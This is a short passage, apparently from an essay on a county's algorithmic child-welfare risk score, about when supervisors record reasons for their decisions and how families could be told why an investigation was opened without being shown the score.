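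The written reasons don't help the family either, because a supervisor has to write them only when she overrides the high-risk default. The county therefore has a record of why it left some high-scoring families alone, but may have no reasons about the score for the families it investigated. The Mie committee likewise asked for reasons when staff leave a child at home. Both rules protect children from an agency's failure to act, but a parent who objects to an investigation needs a record of why the agency opened it.

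Caseworkers are not shown the score because it could bias them. Telling parents the score would bring back that risk, because it could come up in court. The county could avoid much of this risk by giving families the reasons for an investigation without the score, including whether a default applied and which records counted most. A supervisor would then have to know those reasons before signing the decision.
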